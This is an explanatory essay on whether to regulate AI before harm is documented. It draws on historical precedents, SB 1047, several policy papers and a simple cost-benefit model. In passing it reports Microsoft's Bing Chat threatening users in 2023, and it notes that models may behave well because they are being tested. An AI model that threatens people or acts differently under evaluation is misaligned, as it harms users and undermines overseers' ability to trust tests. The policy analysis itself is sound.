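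About 150 people, mostly biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to resume recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger. Low-risk work could go ahead in an ordinary laboratory, riskier work needed sealed rooms or bacteria too weak to survive outside, and a few experiments had to wait. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, made similar guidelines a condition of its grants.

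The guidelines made some research harder. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to make bacteria produce human insulin had to take its experiment to a British germ-warfare establishment, because it needed a laboratory secure enough for work with human genes. Genentech, which produced the insulin first, used a gene built from chemicals, and the strictest rules did not cover such genes.

NIH began to relax the guidelines within three years as evidence came in. For example, researchers found that a mouse virus was much less infectious when they put its DNA into bacteria than in its natural form. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that scientists had since done countless recombinant DNA experiments without a reported incident. The precautions may have prevented accidents in the early years, or there may never have been much danger. The later safety record fits both explanations, though the mouse virus experiments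 favour the second.

Some critics thought Asilomar was too favorable to the scientists. Senator Edward Kennedy objected that scientists alone had decided to impose the pause and then to lift it. When Congress considered binding laws in 1977, many biologists lobbied against them, and none passed. Asking for limits early had helped scientists keep control of the rules, which critics suspect is also AI companies' motive.

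### CFCs before and after the ozone hole

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. American regulators banned CFCs from nearly all aerosol sprays in 1978, before anyone had measured any loss of ozone from them, with exceptions for essential uses such as asthma inhalers. British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985.

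The aerosol ban cost little because other propellants already existed and many shoppers had stopped buying sprays that contained CFCs. But it didn't cover other uses of CFCs, and by the mid-1980s growth in those uses had roughly cancelled out the reduction worldwide. When EPA proposed wider limits in 1980, DuPont, the largest producer, joined other companies in fighting them. DuPont also cut back its research on substitutes, which would cost more than CFCs and were unlikely to sell unless a rule forced customers to switch.

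DuPont reversed its position in 1986 and called for international limits on CFCs. The following year governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Governments already knew about the ozone hole, but scientists did not publish the measurements that tied it to chlorine from CFCs until about two weeks after the signing. DuPont agreed to stop making CFCs only in March 1988, after a scientific panel reported that ozone was also thinning over the Northern Hemisphere.

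The company had commercial reasons to support a treaty. It expected to sell the substitutes, and a rule that covered every country would stop foreign competitors from undercutting it. The treaty still worked. Governments later strengthened it into a full ban, and according to a 2022 United Nations assessment, the ozone layer over Antarctica should return to its 1980 state by about 2066. But some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments agreed to limit those too.

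### Did the early rules and the industry's rules do worse?

| Rule | Who wanted it | Had the harm happened? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats, 1838 | The public; owners objected | Yes | No detectable effect |
| Steamboats, 1852 | The public and western owners | Yes | Explosions fell well below the trend |
| Steamboats, 1871 | The public | Yes | A lasting national inspection service |
| Food and drugs, 1906 | Campaigners | Yes | More honest labels; unsafe drugs stayed legal |
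| Meat, 1906 | The public, then large packers | Filth, yes; few counts of illness | Lasting inspection; unclear effect on health |
| Aviation, 1926 | Much of the industry | Yes | National licensing; years of secrecy about crashes |
| Road vehicles, 1865 | Competing industries | A few deaths | Probably delayed the motor car |
| Recombinant DNA, 1975–76 | Scientists in the field | No | No known accidents; NIH soon relaxed the rules |
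| CFCs in sprays, 1978 | Scientists and campaigners | No | Fewer CFCs in sprays; other uses grew |
| CFC treaty, 1987 | Governments, with DuPont's late support | Ozone loss, yes; cause not settled | The ozone layer is recovering |

The table doesn't support rejecting all safety rules that come before harm or all those that an industry requests. Documented deaths preceded its two weakest laws, the 1838 steamboat act and the drug provisions of 1906. Companies supported the 1852 steamboat act and the CFC treaty, which are among the most successful measures in the table.

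Industry support seems to have most affected the details of these laws. Boat owners escaped the presumption of negligence, packers made taxpayers pay for inspection, and airlines kept accident reports private for a time. A similar concession in an AI law might be a limit on liability, or a testing agency that shares its results only with the developer. It also matters whether the companies asking for a rule will have to obey it. The carriage operators and railways did not have to obey the 1865 rule they asked for. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to obey the federal laws they propose, unless the threshold covered only their competitors.

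The more successful early rules were narrow or easy to change. NIH could rewrite its guidelines without an act of Congress, and the aerosol ban exempted essential uses. The Red Flag requirements, by contrast, covered every self-propelled vehicle, and Parliament took 31 years to remove them.

### The same history applied to SB 1047

A student note published in 2026 in the Washington University Law Review uses the steamboat, food and Red Flag laws to criticise SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. It compares the bill with the 1838 steamboat act because both left important technical details to others, in California's case a state agency and a Board of Frontier Models. It likens the bill's computing threshold to the 1906 drug law, which regulated a medicine's label instead of its effects. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about 3% of the computing needed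 to fall under the bill, but beat frontier models from a few months earlier on one test of ability. The note also warns that companies could influence the board as the meatpackers influenced meat inspection.

These comparisons are useful for spotting defects, but the steamboat comparison supports putting more detail in the statute, while the Red Flag comparison is a reason not to set details before anyone understands the technology. The note objects to SB 1047 on both grounds. It recommends technical expertise, central oversight and regular review, which would help with both problems. For example, it suggests copying the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose inspectors have offices inside power plants but report to managers outside them. Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators is similar, except that his evaluators would come from private groups.

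The steamboat comparison is weakest on evidence, because legislators considering SB 1047 had no AI catastrophe to study. By 1838 boilers had been exploding for more than twenty years, and researchers could burst one in a quarry to find out why. The Franklin Institute's experiments may therefore be a better precedent for AI policy than the act that followed. Langlois and colleagues suggest that the government's research on boilers may have done more for safety than its regulations.

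### A systematic search for precedents

All these cases have one weakness in common, which is that somebody picked them. An opponent of regulation is likely to think of the Red Flag laws, and a supporter of the ozone layer. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, tried to avoid this in the search of federal agencies that put EPA first. Anderson-Samways and colleagues, who did the search, say that researchers had chosen most earlier case studies by intuition. They scored agencies on five measures:

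- how many restrictions an agency's rules contain, counted from words such as "shall" and "must"
- what share of its staff have doctorates
- how heavily it has fined large companies since 2000
- how often its rules mention assessing risk
- how often its rules mention assessing uncertainty

They also tried to measure attention to rare but disastrous events, the category most relevant to AI catastrophes, but dropped that measure because the results were not valid. Sixteen regulators reached the top 5% overall. EPA came first because it was in the top 5% on every measure. Under one way of combining the scores, it got nearly twice as many points as the Federal Reserve, which came second. The list also included the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the office that licenses commercial rocket launches. OSHA just missed the cutoff, at the 94th percentile.

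Three of the sixteen, the Coast Guard, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the FAA, do work that began under the steamboat, food and aviation laws. This counts in favour of those cases, although the Coast Guard and the FDA scored zero for uncertainty.

The search's word counts are an imperfect measure, since they put a programme for growing hemp among the highest-scoring individual regulations. The measure of fines also understates the FDA's enforcement, because the agency usually makes companies stop selling a dangerous product instead of fining them. Most importantly, the search ranked agencies by their resemblance to a possible AI regulator, not by their success. The EPA's first place is a reason to study it, but Anderson-Samways and colleagues warn against treating the ranking as an endorsement.

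No method of selecting cases makes it possible to count what didn't happen. If the precautions on recombinant DNA prevented an epidemic, there are no victims to name, and the precautions look unnecessary. The losses from caution can be just as hard to see, because nobody can list the vehicles that British engineers might have built under looser rules.

There are also too few cases to estimate how often precautionary rules turn out well. If we count the Red Flag laws, Asilomar and the aerosol ban as precautionary rules and say that two of the three turned out well, a standard 95% confidence interval for that rate would run from about 9% to 99%, even if the three had been drawn at random. Narrowing that range would require a large sample of rules with a record of who asked for each one, what harm had already occurred and what happened afterwards. The search for precedents covered the whole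 federal rulebook but collected none of those three facts.

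## The case for and against acting before harm is documented

Too few precautionary rules are on record to show whether acting early is usually worthwhile, so the critics' fourth premise has to rest on reasoning as well as history. They reason that if the rules that worked responded to documented harm, legislators should wait for documented harm before they regulate AI. People who give this advice disagree about what evidence should end the wait, and some of their opponents think waiting makes the evidence harder to get.

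### What the opponents of SB 1047 wanted to see

In August 2024 Zoe Lofgren, a California congresswoman and the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Senator Scott Wiener about his bill, SB 1047. In the letter, which the committee posted (House Science Committee, 2024), she said there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing mass casualties or helping to create weapons, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation. Eight Democrats in the state's congressional delegation opposed the bill, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), from a group of trade associations, went further and called the harms "entirely theoretical".

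Lofgren's better argument was that the bill based developers' liability on standards and evaluations that nobody had yet written, so a company could not be sure whether its model was dangerous in the bill's sense. This objection would hold even if the danger were real. Steamboat inspectors in 1838 had the same problem when they had to apply the word "safe".

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, also wanted rules based on evidence, but the evidence he asked for was an analysis of where AI systems and their abilities were heading. He agreed with Wiener that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. Evidence of a dangerous trend could meet his standard before anyone was hurt, so his position gives the critics' premise little support.

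In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) told Lofgren that the risks were "well-documented". He cited the developers' own statements, national security officials, and a biologist who expected AI models to be able to create new pathogens soon. This was evidence of expert concern and test results, while Lofgren was asking for evidence of injuries, so they could both be right because they meant different things by "documented". On standards, Wiener answered that a legislature that waits for complete clarity will never pass anything. In a statement on the California State Senate website after the veto, he rejected any implication that the bill had no empirical basis.

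### Marginal risk

Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, argues in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) that government should leave existing computer law alone until it understands AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk AI adds to that of existing computer systems. He gives two examples of fears that came to little. People called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release in 2019, but by 2024 much stronger models had been in use for years with minimal effect on security. Others predicted that faked videos would skew the 2024 presidential election, but he had not seen one meaningful case.

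The comparison with existing tools is sound, and good capability evaluations already include it. But Casado also defines marginal risk as a new class of risk that requires a fundamental change in policy. By that definition, a tenfold rise in ordinary break-ins would not count, because break-ins are an old kind of risk. Britain's cyber agency described similar attacks in November 2026, which AI had made faster and cheaper but which relied on familiar weaknesses. Casado's examples show only that two predictions failed, and a forecaster who was wrong about GPT-2 may still be right about a model seven years newer.

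Casado argues in a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated* for regulating how people use AI rather than how companies develop it. At an event covered by Fortune (2024), he acknowledged that a venture capitalist "clearly" has a bias and should not drive the conversation, but said he had been driving it on SB 1047.

### Probabilities that nobody can check

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to basing policy on numerical estimates of existential risk from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they describe such estimates as speculation made to look like measurement. If a weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on a hundred days, anyone can count how often it rained, but nobody can do this for human extinction. In their book *AI Snake Oil*, which *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* quotes, they say there is no past data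 with which to calibrate the predictions.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that by the time concrete evidence of an existential risk appears, it may be too late to act. But they argue that governments have to set priorities, and that governments don't spend much on the risk of alien invasion. They therefore favour policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. Critics of their essay reply that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident in their own claim that restricting AI would probably increase it.

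Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) now take a position that gives less reason for complacency than the critics' premise does. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society, a view that Narayanan and Kapoor developed in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They plan to measure progress towards AI that automates AI research, to give society early warning. In a first trial, expert reviewers rejected research papers written by AI agents. The researchers intend to repeat the trial as models improve.

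Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they put most weight on resilience, or society's ability to withstand misuse. This is a serious challenge to a testing regime, because testing at five leading companies does little about a model that anyone can download a few months later. Updating a hospital's software makes it safer whichever model an attacker uses. Resilience is harder to achieve against an engineered pandemic, because the disease may spread faster than a defence can be prepared.

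### Why waiting can hide the evidence

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that governments cannot count on evidence of harm emerging while they wait, partly because companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in February 2023, the company fixed the fault but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also learn most about what is easy to measure, so they find a model's openly prejudiced statements sooner than its subtler associations. A clean record can also mislead, since the space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

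The paper argues that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer wrote that climate science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". Casper and his colleagues print these statements beside one by Lofgren and other members of Congress, and invite the reader to guess which is which. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to regard a demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay".

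The parallels with tobacco and fossil fuels show that the argument for waiting can be abused, but not that it is wrong about AI. In both cases the danger proved real, and a fair sample would also include fears that faded, such as those about recombinant DNA. The evidence also differed. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking caused lung cancer, so the doctor was asking Congress to disregard evidence it had, while Lofgren was pointing out that a particular kind of evidence did not exist. The tobacco comparison would fit someone who now denied that AI helps attackers break into computers.

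Casper and his colleagues also look at who is asking for evidence. Their main example is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, in which 17 researchers say risks should meet a high standard of proof before governments adopt policies they can't easily reverse. Five of the 17, including a vice president at Meta, had industry ties that the article did not disclose. That was a real failing, but little follows from it about the other twelve. Casper and his colleagues thank one of the twelve, the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song, for discussions.

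Their proposal divides regulation into two kinds. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company may sell. Process regulation governs how developers work, like a rule that the company must print nutrition facts. They accept that poor evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they think it is a reason to hurry process regulation, because registering models, assessing risks, protecting whistleblowers and reporting incidents would all produce the missing evidence.

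The paper lists 15 such measures. By its count, the United States had fully adopted one as of February 2025, a government AI safety institute. State laws have since added several of the others. The paper warns that without such duties, developers have a reason to write less down. Lawyers advise companies that an engineer's email about a design flaw can help the other side in court.

Casper and his colleagues answer the objection that their list would burden developers by saying that the largest companies have already promised to do much of it. They call the downside of registering too many models "practically negligible". That seems right for registration, but their list also includes risk assessments by independent third parties, which would cost more than paperwork. Opponents also fear that disclosure will lead to stricter rules. Casper and his colleagues reply that if it does, it will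 be because legislators found the information persuasive, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

The distinction helps in comparing the companies' June 2026 plans. OpenAI's plan would require tests but would not let anyone block a release, so it is mostly process regulation. Amodei's plan would let the government stop a model, so the demand for better evidence is a stronger objection to it.

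### Whether rules have always followed harm

In an exchange on an online forum, one participant found it strange that the companies best placed to demonstrate safety should be able to tell everyone else to prove danger. The participant argued that Western countries had for half a century made manufacturers ensure that houses, bridges, electronics and toys were safe. Another replied that those rules drew on decades of experience and came only after people had seen harm. The first answered that modern engineers are expected to identify risks before they build, and that it would be perverse to protect innovation by regulating as people did long ago.

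Both sides have a point, because one is talking about classes of product and the other about individual products. Rules for a class of product have usually followed harm from that class, as the American drug laws did. But once the rules exist, each new drug must pass tests even if it has not hurt anyone. Whether AI testing would break with tradition therefore depends on how broadly one defines the class. Software has caused documented harm for decades, and AI models have begun to, but no AI system has caused a pandemic.

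The first participant also argued that courts already hold producers liable for dangers they knew about, even where no regulator exists, and that a developer who ignored an obvious risk would be criminally negligent. The point about liability is broadly right, but the claim of criminal negligence goes too far, because negligence usually leads only to civil damages and criminal liability generally requires a much more serious lapse.

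### An illustrative model of acting now or waiting

The simple arithmetic model below uses invented numbers to illustrate what the two sides would have to believe. None of these writers proposed it.

Suppose a safety rule costs c. With probability p the feared harm is real, and it would cause a loss of L before regulators reacted and adopted the same rule. If they adopt the rule now, it prevents a share e of that loss. When the harm is real, society ends up paying c whether it acts now or later, so acting early wastes money only when the harm is not real. Acting now is better when:

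p × e × L > (1 − p) × c

With p at 5% and c at $1 billion, the right-hand side is $950 million. A perfect rule (e = 1) is worth adopting early if L exceeds $19 billion, and a rule that prevents half the loss if L exceeds $38 billion. The table gives the break-even loss for other values, with c still at $1 billion.

| Probability that the harm is real | Rule prevents all of the loss | Half | A tenth |
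|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $99 billion | $198 billion | $990 billion |
| 5% | $19 billion | $38 billion | $190 billion |
| 20% | $4 billion | $8 billion | $40 billion |

The formula also partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor, because a decision doesn't always require an exact probability. If the loss would be $1 trillion and the rule would prevent half of it, a $1 billion rule is worth adopting at any probability above about 0.2%. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 10% should both support it. If the rule costs $20 billion, the break-even probability rises to nearly 4%, and only the second person should support it. Arguments about probability therefore matter much more for a slowdown of the whole industry than for a reporting law.

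Irreversible harm strengthens the case for acting early. If a harm costs $10 billion a year and stops once a rule takes effect, L depends on how long regulators take. At OSHA's average of seven years and nine months, L would be about $78 billion. If the damage can't be undone, the losses continue after the rule takes effect, and L has to include them. Human extinction is the extreme case. When L is very large, the left side exceeds the right at almost any probability. The formula would then approve nearly every rule that had some chance of working, however expensive, so it would no longer help anyone choose between rules.

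Rules can also be hard to reverse, as Britain's Red Flag laws were. If a mistaken rule costs $1 billion a year and legislators take ten years to repeal it, c is $10 billion, and the $19 billion in the table becomes $190 billion.

A badly aimed rule does worse still, because if the tests check for the wrong danger, e is close to zero and even a very large loss would not justify them. Regulators would also adopt a different rule later, so society would pay for both rules, and the condition becomes p × e × L > c, which is slightly harder to meet. If a rule pushed companies towards something more dangerous, e would be negative.

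The model treats the choice as all or nothing, though a legislature can begin with a weak rule and strengthen it. It omits what regulators learn from an early rule, which is the main benefit Casper and his colleagues expect. It doesn't account for who bears the cost and who is protected, and it assumes that the probability of harm stays the same while companies respond to the rule. The cost c also has to include any benefits of AI that the rule delays, such as new medicines, and nobody can estimate those much better than the harms.

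### A published model of testing and liability

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) presents a fuller economic model of the same problem, in which a developer chooses how novel to make an algorithm. More novelty makes the algorithm more useful but also makes its harm to society more uncertain. The developer suffers from that harm like everyone else but ignores its effect on other people.

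The gap between private and public interest can be very wide. Suppose a society consists of 99 households and one developer, whose algorithm would bring in $100 in sales. Society gains from an immediate release only if the expected harm averages no more than $1 for each of the 100 people. The developer keeps the $100 and counts only its own share of the harm, so it would release the algorithm even if the expected harm averaged as much as $100 per person.

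Guerreiro and colleagues first suppose that nobody can test the algorithm and that its release is irreversible. Under these assumptions, a legal limit on novelty produces the best outcome if it is set at the right level. This result is the closest the paper comes to supporting a cap on computing power, but it depends on the regulator knowing where to set the limit.

They then let the developer try the algorithm on a small group of users before deciding on a full release. Four results follow:

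- Requiring approval before release isn't enough, because the developer still chooses to build something too risky.
- Making the developer pay for all the harm aligns its choices with society's, and no other rule is needed.
- If the developer can't be made to pay more than its revenue, liability alone fails, because the developer doesn't bear the worst outcomes.
- Mandatory testing combined with this limited liability comes close to the best outcome, provided the test is short compared with the time people will use the product.

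The illustrative model is about whether to adopt a given rule before harm appears. Guerreiro and colleagues ask which rule gives developers the right incentives, and the one they arrive at requires testing but gives the government no veto. In that respect it is closer to OpenAI's blueprint, which combines tests and liability, than to Amodei's June plan.

The economists' conclusion depends on a very strong assumption, that a trial on a tiny group reveals the algorithm's harm perfectly and does almost no damage. That might be true for a recommendation system that makes its users miserable, but not for a model that could help one person in ten million make a weapon, because a small trial would probably not include that person. The economists themselves call measuring these harms an arduous task that would need substantial investment by regulators.

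### Whether the tests are good enough

Gary Marcus asked the Senate in 2023 for a safety review of AI like the one for drugs. *An FDA for AI* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines what makes that kind of review work. It uses the term "approval regulation" for a system in which a firm must run tests and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. The tests matter because the regulator can refuse. A drug company also expects to need approval for its next product, so it has good reason not to mislead the regulator about the current one.

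Drug approval depends on conditions that AI mostly lacks. The drug sold in a pharmacy is the same molecule that the company tested. Other people can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools after release, and either change can make it more dangerous. It is unclear whether the modified model is a new product that needs its own approval. A drug that fails its trials poses little risk in storage, but someone can steal a failed model and run it. Some proposals would therefore require approval before training as well as before release.

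Drug regulators also know roughly what to look for. They have studied liver damage for decades, can estimate how often a drug causes it, and know what it does to patients. Nobody has comparable knowledge of catastrophic harm from AI. Red-teaming mainly finds problems the testers have thought of. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of the stress tests that financial regulators ran before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave well because it is being tested, a problem that has become more pressing since they wrote.

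Limited sample sizes make this worse. If a model passes 1,000 independent trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is no more than about 0.3%. At that rate, a hundred million people using the model once each could still see about 300,000 failures. To rule out a failure rate of one in a million with the same confidence, testers would need about three million trials without a failure, and those trials would have to resemble real use.

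False alarms matter too. Suppose 5% of models are dangerous, and a test catches 80% of those but also flags 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag 40 dangerous ones and 95 harmless ones, so about 70% of the flagged models would be safe. At that level of accuracy, a failed test is a good reason to examine a model more closely, but not to ban it automatically.

Carpenter and Ezell identify enforcement as the other main obstacle. Even drug companies neglect their duties after approval. Five years after the FDA approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. AI developers disclose less than drug companies or banks, and some work in countries with looser rules. Training a frontier model does, however, take so much computing power that data centre operators could notice it, which helps the regulator.

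Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI. The FDA's own system took most of a century to develop, and Congress did not require proof that a drug worked until 1962. Regulators might learn from lighter AI rules how to define a model, which tests are informative and how companies evade them. But Carpenter and Ezell admit that under this gradual approach, one of the worst risks could come about while regulators are still learning, and the harm may be irreversible. They also warn against adopting the most restrictive rule just because somebody can imagine the end of the world.

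### Transparency, liability and powers held in reserve

A legislature may decide that the danger is too great to ignore even if the evidence doesn't justify requiring approval before release. It has several less strict options, which the table compares with required approval.

| Course | If the danger proves unreal | If harm builds up slowly | If harm comes suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency law | Some paperwork | Regulators may learn of it sooner | Little protection |
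| Liability | Extra caution and insurance | Developers pay and have reason to improve | Losses may exceed what the developer owns |
| Power held in reserve | Low cost, unless officials misuse it | Officials can act without waiting for a new law | Useful only if there is some warning |
| Approval before release | Every covered model is delayed | Can keep later dangerous models off the market | Can prevent it if the tests work |

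In the illustrative model, a transparency law that costs $10 million and prevents 1% of the loss has the same break-even point as a perfect rule that costs $1 billion, so its low cost doesn't make it a better value. The argument for transparency laws depends on the information they produce, which the model leaves out. If incident reports reveal a danger two years sooner, they shorten the period in which losses accumulate and help officials target the next rule. This works only if the law covers the right incidents, and current state laws leave out most harm from ordinary use.

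Liability does not require an official to predict the danger, and many different plaintiffs can enforce it, as Zephyr Teachout points out. NetChoice also supports liability, but for people who misuse AI rather than the companies that build it. That would do little about the most serious cases, because a terrorist is unlikely to be deterred by a lawsuit and could not pay the damages. Liability for developers works best together with transparency. One measure on Casper and his colleagues' list would let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its peers, so a company could not use its own lack of documentation as a defense.

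A reserve power is one that Congress grants in advance but officials may use only after making a specified finding. Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026, with its test of imminent risk, takes this form. Such a power imposes little burden until officials use it. It also shortens the delay before regulators react, which reduces L and so makes it safer to wait for evidence. Without such a statute, the government may intervene anyway, as the Trump administration did when it improvised controls in the summer of 2026. A statute could at least have set out the grounds for those controls and a right of appeal.

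The main difficulty is deciding how much proof to require. Proof of imminent catastrophe might not exist until the catastrophe had begun, so a power that requires it could go unused, as OSHA's emergency standards did for decades. If too little proof is required, an administration could use the power to punish a company it disliked. Congress could reduce that danger by making each order expire after a few weeks unless a court or an independent panel renewed it.

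Timing matters most for open models. Officials can order a company to switch off a model it runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall the copies once a developer has published the weights. Wiener told Lofgren that, for this reason, SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut down only the models still in their possession. A reserve power over open models would therefore have to be used before release, when the only evidence is likely to come from tests.
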